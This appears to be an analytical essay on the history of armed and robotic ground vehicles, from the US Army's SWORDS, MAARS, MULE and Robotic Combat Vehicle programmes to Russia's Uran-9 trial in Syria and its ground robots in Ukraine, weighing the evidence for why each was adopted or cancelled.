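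Quinn, who had an obvious interest in selling more robots, agreed that the Army had no tactics for armed ones but saw this as a "chicken or the egg" problem. Soldiers could not work out tactics until they had enough robots to train with, and the Army would not buy more robots without tactics. England also thought that a unit had to train with robots and use them on a mission before anyone could write doctrine. The lack of tactics was a good reason to delay combat, but it was a weak reason to need 80 robots first, because a few at a training base would have been enough to start with. The Army took that approach with the next model.

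Limited funding also held up the 80 robots, an Army spokesman said in summer 2007, noting that SWORDS was not a programme of record. Zecca told Wired, in an interview quoted in the blog post *Robot Soldiers* (2007), "It's not a priority for the Army, yet." At $200,000 each, the 80 robots would have cost about $16 million, half the value of the first LS3 contract. The Army could have found that sum for something it badly wanted. By 2008, according to Magnuson, the responsible office had still not asked for the money.

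Foster-Miller later claimed that the military had never planned to buy more than three. The Army's authorisation of 80 contradicts that.

Doubts about safety best explain why the three robots were confined to their sandbags. Lack of money can't explain it, because the Army had already paid for them and shipped them. Low priority better explains why the other 80 never came, since the Army was already holding back funds in the summer of 2007, when Zecca was still passing on good news from Iraq. Zecca expected the Army to change its mind once the robots got into firefights, but they had little chance to prove themselves in one while they couldn't leave their sandbags.

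### Would a reliable SWORDS have been a good idea?

In 2010, Shay argued on three grounds that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan should not use armed ground robots, even with a human operator making every decision to fire.

The first concerns the law of war, which requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians. That was already hard when insurgents wore no uniform. An operator sees the scene through a camera, which has a narrower view and captures less detail than the human eye, and usually hears it through a microphone. Because he is close by, he also has to watch for threats to himself. Shay expected the poorer view and the distraction to cause more mistakes.

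Her second argument is about civilians. American doctrine held that defeating an insurgency depended on winning the population's trust, which meant using little force and accepting more risk to soldiers. Shay thought that driving a robot into a family's home and opening fire would damage that trust, because people would conclude that Americans preferred to endanger them rather than risk their own soldiers.

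The third rests on the professional ethic of soldiers, who may inflict harm partly because they accept the risk of suffering it. Shay worried that this ethic was already weak. In a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, only about 40 per cent agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property. She argued that robots would distance such troops further from the effects of their actions and make abuses easier.

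The United States was already firing missiles from Predator drones, whose operators sat thousands of miles away. Shay argued that drones differ from armed ground robots because a drone can be the only way to reach a target in remote mountains or in a country where America has no troops, and it can circle quietly until the target moves away from other people. The soldiers who use a ground robot are already near the target and could attack it with their own weapons.

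This shows that drones are sometimes more necessary than ground robots, not that ground robots are unnecessary. A soldier outside a building may be 50 metres from a gunman and still have no safe way to reach him. Shay acknowledged that an armed robot could protect soldiers there, but said their safety couldn't justify more danger to civilians. So the argument depends on whether robots would lead to more mistakes.

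That is less certain than Shay suggests. An operator behind a wall sees less than a soldier in the doorway, but he may have more time, since he doesn't have to shoot first to stay alive. Shay lists the ability to wait as an advantage of drones but never considers it for ground robots. Nobody had compared the error rates of soldiers with and without an armed robot. The survey doesn't provide that comparison either, because it measured attitudes and conduct among troops who mostly fought in person, and did not test whether distance makes either worse.

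Her points about risk and distance apply even more strongly to drone operators, who face no physical danger. If those points rule out armed ground robots, they also rule out drones unless military necessity justifies them. Her argument about civilians is stronger. It doesn't depend on error rates, because a family may resent a machine gun on tracks in its house even if the operator never makes a mistake. It applies much less to a robot guarding the edge of a base, which is close to what SWORDS did.

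### MAARS and Gladiator

Foster-Miller's next robot, MAARS (Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System), addressed many of the mechanical complaints. The gun on SWORDS had made it liable to tip over. MAARS was wider and longer, with a lower centre of gravity and a fully rotating turret that let the operator point the gun away from civilians. It weighed 350 pounds and carried a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers. Its operator could also speak through loudspeakers or dazzle people with a green laser before using force, according to Space War's *QinetiQ North America Ships First MAARS Robot* (2008).

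Soldiers experimented with MAARS at Fort Benning, Georgia, in late 2008. In AFCEA's *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, Charles Dean of Foster-Miller recalled that the quiet electric robots crept up on the opposing side at night and listened to its conversations. The opponents sent teams to hunt the robots, and Dean said the operators "killed" every team. Although this is the manufacturer's account of a mock battle with no live ammunition, it weakens one of Shay's supporting points, that a soldier could approach a target more quietly than a robot.

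England called MAARS the best armed robot of its kind but warned that the experiments weren't a rigorous assessment. He still worried about how it would fit into a squad of nine. The soldier steering the robot can't use a rifle at the same time. The others may have to give the robot covering fire, and if it breaks down they can't leave its machine gun for the enemy, so a robot meant to protect soldiers could put them in more danger.

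He proposed to compare how well a unit performed a mission with and without the robot, then to try the robot overseas, and to seek a programme of record only if both went well. Even the first step depended on finding money and a unit with time to spare.

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which also tested the LS3, funded a demonstration of MAARS in 2010. In January 2015, more than six years after the first delivery, the laboratory was still deciding whether the robot suited the Marines. An engineer there said it was too small to ram through doors and too big to move easily through tight corridors (Marine Corps Times' *Marine Corps considers new unmanned tank micro drones* (2015)). Forces News' *MAARS Mission* reports that commanders also worried that the gun's bullets could travel beyond the range of the robot's sensors and hit people the operator could not see. Better wiring would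 not reduce that risk. Neither service seems to have announced a rejection, but in his later column Magnuson found no programme of record for armed ground robots in either.

The Marines had earlier begun developing a larger armed robot of their own, Gladiator, after leaving a joint project with the Army, which had chosen to wait for a more ambitious family of vehicles. "They needed something sooner, so we settled for much less capability," the programme's manager said (Tiron, *Marine Gladiator charges ahead*). Marines tried Gladiator with non-lethal weapons in riot-control exercises in November 2003 (Rhodes, 2003, *Rise of the Machines*). In February 2005 a team led by Carnegie Mellon University won a $26.4 million contract to finish the design and build six prototypes, which Marines were to evaluate in 2006 (Carnegie Mellon University, *Gladiator*). If the prototypes worked, the Marines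 could have had about 200 Gladiators by 2009, at $300,000 to $400,000 each (Defense Industry Daily, *USMC Gladiators to Pack a SWARM*).

There is little record of how Gladiator ended. Defense Media Network's *Marine Corps Unmanned Systems* dates the cancellation to shortly after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which can't be right if the main contract came in 2005. The Pentagon's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R2 Exhibit)* shows Gladiator's funding falling from $9.5 million in 2006 to $4 million in 2007 and nothing in 2008, which suggests the program ended around 2007. A zero in one budget line can also mean that development had finished on schedule, but no purchase followed.

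In the early 2010s, a Marine official told Defense Media Network that the Corps had not looked at armed ground robots in almost ten years and had left them out of its plans. Yet the Corps's laboratory had paid for the MAARS demonstration in 2010, so experiments with armed robots could continue even though the Corps had no plans to buy them. Over the same ten years, the Marines went from no ground robots to several hundred for dealing with roadside bombs.

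## What went wrong with Russia's Uran-9 in Syria, and why was it adopted anyway?

Russia tried the Uran-9 in combat conditions in Syria. It is a much larger armed robot than the three SWORDS robots that the US Army kept behind sandbags. In April 2018 a researcher from Russia's Defence Ministry reported that the trial had gone badly. Nine months later the Russian army accepted the robot into service.

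### A small tank without a crew

The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle about five metres long, roughly half the length of a tank, and weighs 10 to 12 tonnes. Its turret carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, up to four Ataka anti-tank missiles and short-range incendiary rockets. An operator and a commander control it by radio from an armoured truck. According to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*, the Uran-9's armour stops bullets and shell splinters but perhaps not heavy machine guns or anti-tank grenades.

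The Uran-9 was meant to scout ahead of infantry and engineers and give them fire support, especially in towns. The designers intended its control truck to stay up to three kilometres behind, and using several robots as a team could extend that distance to six (Bendett, 2018, *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*).

Russian military thinkers already had a role for a machine like the Uran-9, a kind of backing the LS3 and SWORDS never had. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a review for the US Army of Russian military writing, cites analysts who saw five purposes for American robots, including lightening soldiers' loads and improving supply, but who put armed robots first for Russia. A 2017 article in a Russian army journal forecast that robots would make up 30 per cent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025.

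### The faults and their causes

The researcher was Andrei Anisimov of the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, who spoke at a conference at a naval academy in St Petersburg. The table combines the results in Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* with a fuller translation on the blog btvtinfo (2019).

| Part | Intended or advertised | In Syria |
|---|---|---|
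| Control link | About 3 km | 300–500 m on average among low buildings; 17 losses of control of up to a minute and two of up to an hour and a half |
| Sights | About 6 km by day, half that at night | No more than 2 km; the thermal channel failed twice |
| Cannon | Automatic fire | Six "delays" and one failure |
| Missiles | Range of about 6 km | Eight faults in the launch circuits |
| Firing on the move | Not stated | Impossible, because neither weapons nor sights were stabilised |
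| Running gear | Not stated | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs, often needing repair in the field |

The control link was the most damaging problem. An antenna on a vehicle is so low that even small houses can block its signal. The link reached only 300 to 500 metres, so the operators could use the robot in just 1 to 3 per cent of the area that a three-kilometre range would have covered. They also had to bring their truck close enough to the fighting for an enemy to shoot at it, which removed much of the reason for having a robot.

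Nobody has reported that the Uran-9 moved or fired by itself, so "loss of control" probably means it stopped responding. But The National Interest's *One of Russia's Newest Pieces of Military Hardware* (2018) asked whether any of the losses happened while the weapons were firing, and no published account answers that. The robot supposedly had software that could follow a preset route and avoid obstacles without a signal. If that software had worked, the robot could have come back if it had merely driven out of range. The two long losses suggest that the software failed, that nobody had switched it on, or that something other than distance had broken the link.

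StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) blames the poor sights on the link too, because it could not carry all the data from the cameras. StrategyPage names no sources, but its explanation fits btvtinfo's report that the operators had low-resolution, monochrome screens. A vehicle that is 20 dots wide on such a screen at two kilometres would be about seven dots wide at six, which may be too few to tell a tank from a lorry. A separate device for spotting enemy sights also failed to find them and gave false signals. Such devices usually shine a laser and detect its reflection from a lens, so other shiny objects in a town can confuse them.

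Tanks can fire on the move because gyroscopes sense the tilt of the hull and motors turn the gun to compensate. The Uran-9 had no such system. A one-degree tilt on rough ground would shift its aim by about 35 metres at a range of two kilometres. The operator's picture would also shake, so the robot had to stop to look and to shoot. The army could have discovered this fault without going to Syria. Bendett noticed a hint of it in an earlier publicity video, in which the robot fired its machine gun while driving but its cannon only when standing still.

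The cannon's "delays" are harder to explain, but they may have been jams. The usual Russian word for a jammed gun, *zaderzhka*, also means "delay", and btvtinfo lists the six cases as faults in the gun itself. The National Interest instead took them to mean that the robot carried out firing commands late, and on one occasion not at all. If the gun was jamming, a better radio would not have helped. A jam is also more serious on a robot, because there is no crew inside to clear it.

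The rollers and springs may have been too weak. StrategyPage suggests the operators also damaged them by driving into rubble and tree stumps that a driver inside the vehicle would have seen.

According to Bendett's summary, Anisimov concluded that robots like the Uran-9 would need another 10 to 15 years before they could fight effectively. He thought that until then armies should use them for single attacks on fixed defences or, preferably, as stationary guns, always alongside other troops and with a repair crew nearby. The US Army had reached much the same conclusion about its SWORDS robots.

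### How good is the evidence?

All these figures come from one conference paper. Defence Blog publicised it in June 2018, Bendett summarised it in English soon afterwards, and most later articles repeat one or the other. Bendett qualified his summary with "if true". Still, Anisimov worked for the ministry that was buying the robot and had no obvious reason to invent faults in it. He may have stressed the faults to put pressure on the manufacturer, but that would not make the counts wrong.

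The bigger problem is that nobody published how many hours the robots operated, so no one can calculate a failure rate for the link, the cannon or the missiles. If they ran for 20 hours, nineteen losses of control would be about one an hour, which few soldiers would put up with, but over 400 hours it would be one every 21 hours, which might be tolerable for some tasks. The short control range and the missing stabilisers are stronger evidence against the robot because they limited it however long the trial lasted.

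Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) makes the results look even worse by giving the control range as 33 to 54 metres instead of 300 to 500. The correct range equals 328 to 546 yards, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point and mistook yards for metres. That article and Business Insider India's *Russia's Uran-9 robot tank reportedly performed horribly in Syria* (2018), which gives the correct range, both put the robot among high-rise buildings. In Anisimov's account the buildings were low, which makes the short range more worrying, since taller ones would normally block more of the signal.

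Sources also disagree on when the trial took place. StrategyPage says 2016, Army Recognition says May 2017, and Military Periscope (2019) says 2018. In January 2017, Sputnik's *Russia Mulls Sending Uran-9 Combat Robots to Syria* (2017) was still discussing British press reports that the robots might go there soon, which makes 2016 unlikely. Anisimov presented his results in the first week of April 2018. The trial therefore most likely took place between early 2017 and early 2018. Army Recognition's May date may be a misunderstanding, because the ministry publicly confirmed the trial in May 2018.

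### From Syria to formal adoption

That confirmation was much more positive than Anisimov's paper. The ministry announced that the Uran-9 had proved itself in Syria, along with the Uran-6, an unarmed mine-clearing robot (Atherton (2018), in *Russia confirms its armed robot tank was in Syria*). Russian media had released video of the Uran-6 at work, but Atherton noted that no observer had spotted the Uran-9 in Syria. Bendett knew of only one supposed sighting, a blurry photograph that turned out to show an old T-55 tank. Russia then put the Uran-9 in that month's Victory Day parade in Red Square, as The Independent's *Victory Day 2018* (2018) had said it would.

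In September an industry source said the robot had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment", according to Jane's *Russia upgrades Uran-9 combat UGV* (2018). The source also said engineers were improving the robot's range, response time and data bandwidth. These were among its main weaknesses in the trial, so even the manufacturer's side seems to have accepted part of the criticism.

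In January 2019 Vladimir Dmitriev, the head of Kalashnikov, which makes the Uran-9, announced that the army had adopted the robot and that the first production order was almost complete (Task & Purpose). The engineers may have fixed some of the faults by then, but no one seems to have published results from a second urban trial, so we can't tell how much better the adopted version was.

Russia adopted the Uran-9 partly because the project was already well advanced. The army had reportedly bought 22 of the robots in 2016. The American Foreign Policy Council reported that in March 2018, before Anisimov spoke, a Defence Ministry general said official tests would finish that year. Rejecting the robot would have meant admitting failure soon after showing it to the world, while Russia was offering it for export.

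Prestige is therefore a reasonable explanation, but an inferred one, since no official gave it as a reason. The army may also have wanted some robots to develop tactics with, as Foster-Miller had argued for SWORDS. Its later purchases fit that explanation. MilitaryLeak's *Russian armed forces to receive 20 Uran-9 unmanned combat ground vehicle* (2021) reports that another 20 robots were ready for delivery in April 2021, in five sets of four, each with a command truck.

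That September the Uran-9 operated among ordinary troops for the first time, in the Zapad-2021 exercise. Kommersant's *Russian military uses Uran-9 and Nerekhta robots in exercises for the first time* (2021) reported the ministry's claim that it had destroyed targets at 3,000 to 5,000 metres. The Ataka missile can reach that far, but in Syria the operators could not identify targets beyond 2,000 metres. Either the sights had improved or the operators had help finding the targets, which is easy to arrange on a training ground. The troops were also practising defence, a task much closer to the stationary role Anisimov had recommended than to an assault on a town.

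Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine five months later gave the army a strong reason to use a robot that could spare its soldiers. Yet *From Hype to Humiliation*, by Kohanets, reports that Defence Blog had found no verified combat use of the Uran-9 there by October 2025, and no known export contract. There seem to have been no confirmed sightings in combat in 2026 either. A few dozen vehicles could have escaped notice, or the army could have held them back for fear of losing them. But if it had adopted the robot mainly to fight with it, or to learn how, there should be some evidence of its use after nearly five years of war. The army more likely adopted it for prestige and because the project already had momentum. Adoption also committed the army to little, because it bought few of the robots and no commander had to rely on them.

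### The robots Russia used instead

Russian units in Ukraine have used much simpler ground robots, many improvised in workshops. Kohanets described their roles in 2025 as niche, but by 2026 the robots had become common. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) counts 460 hits on Russian ground robots in January, 215 in March and 511 in August.

Ukraine's figures for Russian ground robot losses are one side's claims about its enemy, and they conflict. By late November the total for 2026 had passed 4,000, but the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). One count may include robots that were damaged and repaired, or hit more than once. Even the lower figure is many times the number of Uran-9s that Russia is known to have ordered.

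The small robots are still often destroyed, but Russia can keep using them because it can replace them. In August Ukraine reported about 16 hits a day. At that rate, 40 Uran-9s would last less than three days. The small robots' work is also less demanding than the Uran-9's. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that the losses are forcing Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs, which implies that many of the robots were carrying supplies. A robot that brings ammunition to a trench does not have to identify a target two kilometres away or fire a cannon, and if it loses its signal, the army loses a cheap vehicle and its load.

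Russia is still pursuing large armed robots. In autumn 2026 it brought Shturm, a robot built from a tank, to an exercise in the Chelyabinsk region. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *An assault robot tank has appeared at Russian military exercises* (2026) traces the project to 2018 and says its designers took account of experience in Syria. Shturm has a short-barrelled 125 mm gun. Its operators follow in a vehicle built on the same tank chassis, so they have armour if they have to stay close to keep radio contact. Shturm also has seats for a crew, so soldiers can drive it from inside.

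The Greek journalist Stavrou (*Shturm*, 2026) reports that during the exercise Shturm repeatedly lost its radio link to the control vehicle and got stuck in mud. Deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov nevertheless said that crewless tanks had shown "high effectiveness", and the ministry is preparing separate units for them (Gordeev, *Yevkurov*, 2026).

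## Why did the US Army cancel its robotic vehicles twice?

The US Army twice cancelled robotic vehicles before it had finished testing them, whereas Russia adopted the Uran-9 after a poor trial. In 2011 the Army ended the MULE, whose navigation system had never been independently tested. In 2025 it halted the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) about two months after reportedly choosing a company to build it.

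### A carrier that outgrew its platoon

The MULE, short for Multifunction Utility/Logistics and Equipment vehicle, was a six-wheeled robot Lockheed Martin developed for Future Combat Systems (FCS). The Army began FCS in 2003 to replace much of its equipment with crewed and uncrewed vehicles on a shared computer network, at an expected cost of about $160 billion, according to the defence reporter Malenic. The MULE had three versions on one chassis: one for carrying equipment, one for dealing with mines, and one with weapons. The Army's acquisition magazine, Army AL&T (2008), put it in the 7,000-pound class and predicted that it would be common in every brigade within 20 years.

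The transport version was supposed to carry equipment and recharge batteries for an infantry platoon. The robot grew as designers added communications systems and other equipment. By 2009 a Chinook, the Army's heavy-lift helicopter, could carry the robot but not the platoon with it, so a commander would have needed a second helicopter. If a soldier with kit weighs 280 pounds, a 7,000-pound robot takes the place of 25 soldiers.

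Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, the requirements officer who had opposed sending SWORDS into combat, left the MULE out of an assessment in the summer of 2009. He told AFCEA that units did not want it, so he would accept it only if the Army's leaders pressed him to. England judged from the MULE's size, not from failures in field trials, that it would not suit the soldiers it was for. He began writing new requirements for a small, semi-autonomous carrier for a single squad, with a battery charger and few extras. The Army later bought a load carrier for squads.

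### The end of the MULE

The Pentagon formally cancelled FCS on 23 June 2009, according to *DOD memo sets tone for Army's future after FCS* (Robinson, 2009), but some of its parts survived. In a January 2010 letter, the Army told Congress that it was ending the transport and mine-clearing MULEs. Malenic reports that the Army had judged them unsuited to "rapidly changing threats" and its future missions. *Army Still Looking at Robo Mules* (2011) dates the decision to late 2009, so the letter probably announced a decision the Army had already made.

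Lockheed Martin pointed out that the armed version had not been cancelled and made up about 90 per cent of planned production (*Lockheed MULE Still Kicking* (2010)). Lockheed Martin (2005) had announced that the first prototypes were due in the third quarter of 2010. If that schedule still held, the Army dropped two of the three versions before soldiers could have tried a finished prototype of either.

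The armed version lasted until 29 July 2011. According to *Why the Army Killed the Robotic Vehicle MULE*, a *Popular Mechanics* article, the Army said that other programmes had matched or surpassed the MULE's work on autonomous navigation. GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) shows that this judgement rested on thin evidence. A team of robotics experts had spent ten days comparing the Army's system with six others, including Google's driverless car, without running field tests or using existing test data. They concluded that the system offered nothing unique in basic navigation, but noted that it had driven off-road, while the commercial systems had run almost entirely on paved roads.

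By then the contractor, General Dynamics Robotic Systems, had finished about 90 per cent of the hardware and 75 per cent of the software. It had demonstrated the system on nine vehicles, which avoided obstacles and followed a leader at moderate speeds. It had not finished the harder tasks of driving faster and safely following a soldier on foot. Each system was expected to cost about $250,000, less than the estimate for GUSS, the self-driving vehicle that the Marines later tried alongside the LS3.

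A more basic problem was that the Army had no approved requirement for such a robot. It had planned to put the system on a new vehicle that could deal with roadside bombs, among other jobs, but users' priorities kept changing. The contractor was still working to the old FCS specification, which included extra sensors so that a vehicle could drive backwards as fast as forwards. Another year of development would have cost $35 million to $50 million. Cancelling the system and its vehicle freed about $2.5 billion over five years, so most of the saving came from robots the Army would no longer buy.

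Poor test results did count against other remnants of FCS, though the MULE never reached that stage of testing. In 2011 GAO reported that most of the first group of systems had shown little or no military utility in recent tests, and the Army had since terminated several.

### Light, medium and heavy

The Army's January 2019 plan for the RCV, which the Congressional Research Service obtained, described three robots that would scout ahead of crewed armoured vehicles and guard their flanks.

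| Version | Weight | Transport | Weapons | Attitude to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 10 tons | One by helicopter | Self-defence weapons, anti-tank missiles or recoilless guns | Expendable |
| Medium | 10–20 tons | One in a C-130 aircraft | Enough to defeat light to medium armour | "Durable", meaning harder to destroy than the Light |
| Heavy | 20–30 tons | Two in a C-17 aircraft | Enough to defeat any known armoured vehicle | Should survive as well as a crewed vehicle |

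In January 2020 the Army chose QinetiQ to build four Light vehicles and Textron to build four Medium ones. It began experiments with soldiers without waiting for these vehicles.

### What soldiers found

In July and August 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, carried out reconnaissance and live-fire exercises using four M113s, an old type of tracked personnel carrier, as stand-ins for the future robots. Each M113 had a machine gun and cameras facing in all directions. The soldiers controlled them from touchscreens inside two modified Bradley fighting vehicles, which held six people each.

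The robots were good at finding the enemy while the soldiers stayed under cover. Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, was also "blown away" by a map that showed soldiers where each robot was. But the software that helped recognise targets worked only when the vehicle was stationary, and the guns needed better stabilisation on rough ground.

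*Robotic Combat Vehicles Display Next-Gen Features in Live-Fire Exercises*, an Army article reprinted by Soldier Systems, includes soldiers' complaints about the vehicles. Sergeant Matthew Morris could not see down steep slopes and worried that the vehicle would overturn. Sergeant Scott Conklin thought two people could handle the workload, but the pace of working with the all-round cameras made the robots hard to operate. An engineer said the sensors could not tell a small puddle from one eight feet deep. The radio worked up to 2,000 metres, but the soldiers struggled to reach that range in dense forest.

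The Army concluded that such robots would help a unit once dependable control links, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement had matured (Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*). The Russian Uran-9 had been weak in the same areas in Syria, which makes it harder to blame its failure on poor workmanship alone.

Engineers tested the link in New Jersey the next spring by driving radios on Humvees through towns, woods and open ground while simulating enemy jamming. Directional antennas helped by strengthening the signal towards friendly vehicles and shutting out the jammers. One purpose was to find out how much bandwidth each section of robots could have (Douglas (2021), in *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications*).

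In summer 2022 a cavalry squadron at Fort Hood, Texas, tried 12 robots, this time including Light and Medium prototypes, with six control vehicles. Four platoons practised reconnaissance and security against other soldiers playing a well-equipped enemy. A technician told Aliotta that the soldiers were becoming comfortable with sending robots on risky reconnaissance and talked about needing fewer people on missions. Major Cory Wallace, who led work on the robots' requirements, warned that a robot would "rarely leave the motor pool" unless it was useful and reliable.

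Soldiers also preferred a mouse and keyboard to the elaborate steering wheels, like those in Formula One cars, that they were given in some experiments. One operator, who played a tank video game every day, was sure he could run several robots with a mouse and keyboard (DefenseScoop's *'The simpler, the better'*).

Coffman called the Fort Carson experiment "100% successful because we learned". Learning is a fair standard for an experiment of that kind, though it makes the results hard for outsiders to judge. The Army said a third party would evaluate the crews and vehicles there, but no full evaluation of either experiment seems to be public. The available accounts are mostly remarks by officials and a few soldiers in the Army's own articles, without counts of breakdowns or lost links.

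### Too close to the robot

After Fort Hood, the Army replaced the three sizes with a single vehicle and opened a new competition in April 2023. In September, McQ, Textron, General Dynamics and Oshkosh shared $24.7 million to build two prototypes each. The Army planned to spend just over $900 million on development between 2023 and 2029, and to give the first unit its robots in 2028.

Experiments with the older prototypes continued, but the radio link was still short in an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2024. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024) reports that the control vehicle had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of its robots in the open, and within as little as 500 metres among trees or buildings. That range was no better than at Fort Carson four years earlier. If a robot is 3 kilometres from an enemy and its operators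 are 2 kilometres behind it, a missile like the Uran-9's, which can reach about 6 kilometres, could hit the operators too.

A satellite link would let operators stay much further back, but Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, feared it could add more than 250 milliseconds of delay. At 20 miles an hour a vehicle travels more than two metres in that time, so an operator would probably overcorrect the steering, and a shot could miss. Dean also wanted video as sharp as 4K television, but Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who led work on the requirements, pointed out that the Army could not reserve a large part of its network for robots when everyone else in the battle needed it too.

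The Army therefore considered easier early jobs, such as laying smoke or clearing a path through a minefield. Dean thought a smoke-laying vehicle would be useful, but it was far less ambitious than the armed scout the Army had set out to build.

The robots also needed more people than planned. At Fort Irwin, five soldiers in one control vehicle ran two robots. In July 2024, the squadron from the Fort Hood experiment tried to run four robots from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third (Lacdan, 2024, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*). If each vehicle still held five soldiers, that was 15 people for four robots, nearly as many per robot as the four who crew an Abrams tank. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) noted that the extra soldiers would have to be near the front.

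### The software that was supposed to help

Better autonomy would have eased both problems. The Army planned to use its own software, the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), which it had been developing for more than 12 years.

In spring 2024 the Army tried RTK on trucks in Saudi Arabia. Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024) reports that the software mistook speed bumps and bridges for obstacles, and either stopped the truck or switched off the robotic mode. The trucks had safety drivers who could take over. On an RCV, someone up to two kilometres away would have to do so by radio, so every false alarm would add traffic to the link when the software was supposed to reduce it.

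Companies complained that the Army was assembling the RCV from separately developed parts with no clear plan for joining them, and that it was ignoring better commercial software. The Senate Armed Services Committee also urged the Army to reconsider paying for RTK. Dean replied that using software from several sources would keep the Army from depending on one company, and that paying a company for every change would be expensive.

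The Army's off-road assessment in June 2024 weakened the companies' case. The official said industry was "nowhere near" where people thought and there was "still a lot of development to do". The Army doesn't seem to have released scores, such as how many miles each system drove before a soldier had to take over. It was also judging possible replacements for its own software, so its verdict is weak evidence about whether RTK or a commercial product was better. But the Army had no obvious reason to exaggerate how immature the whole field was while it was trying to keep the RCV going. That November, Dean called the technology "not that great" and said it needed "a lot of interventions where the soldier has to step in" (Minadeo (2024), in *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*).

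In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service asked why the Army was about to choose a single vendor while such large problems remained. One possible reason is that the Army was buying the vehicle and the software separately, and the vehicle could be ready before the software, though it would still have needed constant supervision.

### The halt

In early March 2025, three people familiar with the programme said that Textron's Ripsaw M3 had won, although the Army would not confirm it (Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron's Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say*). At about the same time, Army leaders put the RCV on a list of cuts for a Pentagon exercise that was moving 8 per cent of the budget to higher priorities. On 1 May Dean emailed staff that the "RCV will stop development".

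In Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*, an unnamed Army source objected to paying almost $3 million per vehicle. A second Army source confirmed the reasoning, but the Army never published a calculation. It is also unclear whether the price included weapons and software, or how many vehicles it was based on.

Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, told Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll that canceling the RCV was "terribly unfair and a real mistake" and that he should review the decision (Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*). She saw the vehicle as the kind of innovation the Pentagon needed. She also had a local interest in the contract, because she represents Maine, where Textron's subsidiary Howe & Howe developed the Ripsaw.

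### Did the trials end the RCV?

The trials alone are a poor explanation, because the Army had known since 2020 about the main problems, which were the radio's short range and the robots' poor ability to drive themselves. It still opened a second competition and reportedly picked a winner. It also kept going after learning in July 2024 that it needed a third control vehicle.

The successor is better evidence of what the Army objected to. In August 2025 the Army asked companies about an Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle (UGCRV). Breaking Defense obtained the request, and its *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) reports that the Army wanted a price below $650,000. The public notice, the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle (UGCRV)* (2025), confirms the project but gives no price. The robot had to carry at least 2,200 pounds, reach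 25 miles an hour off-road and travel 140 miles. Soldiers would be able to steer it remotely, and its software would let it drive between set points, follow a leader or stand guard.

That is a modest amount of autonomy. The Army was willing to consider another robot that soldiers could steer, at less than a quarter of the RCV's price, which suggests that it objected more to the price than to the lack of self-driving. If self-driving had been the main problem, the Army would probably have waited for better software or demanded much more of it. However, the two vehicles may not be equivalent, and a request for information only describes what the Army would like.

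Budget pressure explains why Army leaders marked the RCV for cuts just as the competition was ending, but not why they picked this programme. The Pentagon's instructions for the cuts protected "autonomous systems". They did not mention ground vehicles, but the Army could have argued that the RCV qualified. The Army also stopped buying Humvees and M10 Booker light tanks that spring, so it was not singling out robots.

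The war in Ukraine probably affected the decision too, but the evidence is indirect. In March 2025 the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, said the Army probably would not keep buying the same things after so much technological change. The previous autumn, Army officers had cited Ukraine when discussing robots. But the Army opened the second RCV competition more than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion, and neither Dean's email nor the two Army sources gave the war as a reason for the halt.

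Price is therefore the best-supported reason, and the trials mattered because they showed how little the Army would get for its money. Four robots at $3 million each would have cost $12 million, and the Army would also have needed three armoured control vehicles and their crews close behind them.

### Back to carrying supplies

It is unclear what became of the UGCRV. The Army's later projects have moved towards supply. In April 2026, the Army asked for robots that could carry supplies over the last stretch to the front and bring casualties back (U.S. Army's *Capability Program Executive (CPE) Mission Autonomy Commercial Solution Opening (CSO)* (2026)). SOFX's *Army's New Robotics Hub Seeks Dual-Role UGV for Resupply and Casualty Evacuation* traces that request directly to Ukraine's experience. The war's influence is therefore much clearer in what the Army wanted next than in the halt.

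The Pentagon planned a demonstration of ground robots in North Dakota for October 2026, with soldiers trying them in realistic conditions. Its list of missions included reconnaissance, supply, bomb disposal and casualty evacuation. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) still lists autonomous obstacle avoidance as only a "desired" capability. The Marine Corps has gone a little further, awarding a $20 million production contract for autonomous ground vehicles in June (Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). That amount would have bought about seven RCVs at the reported price.

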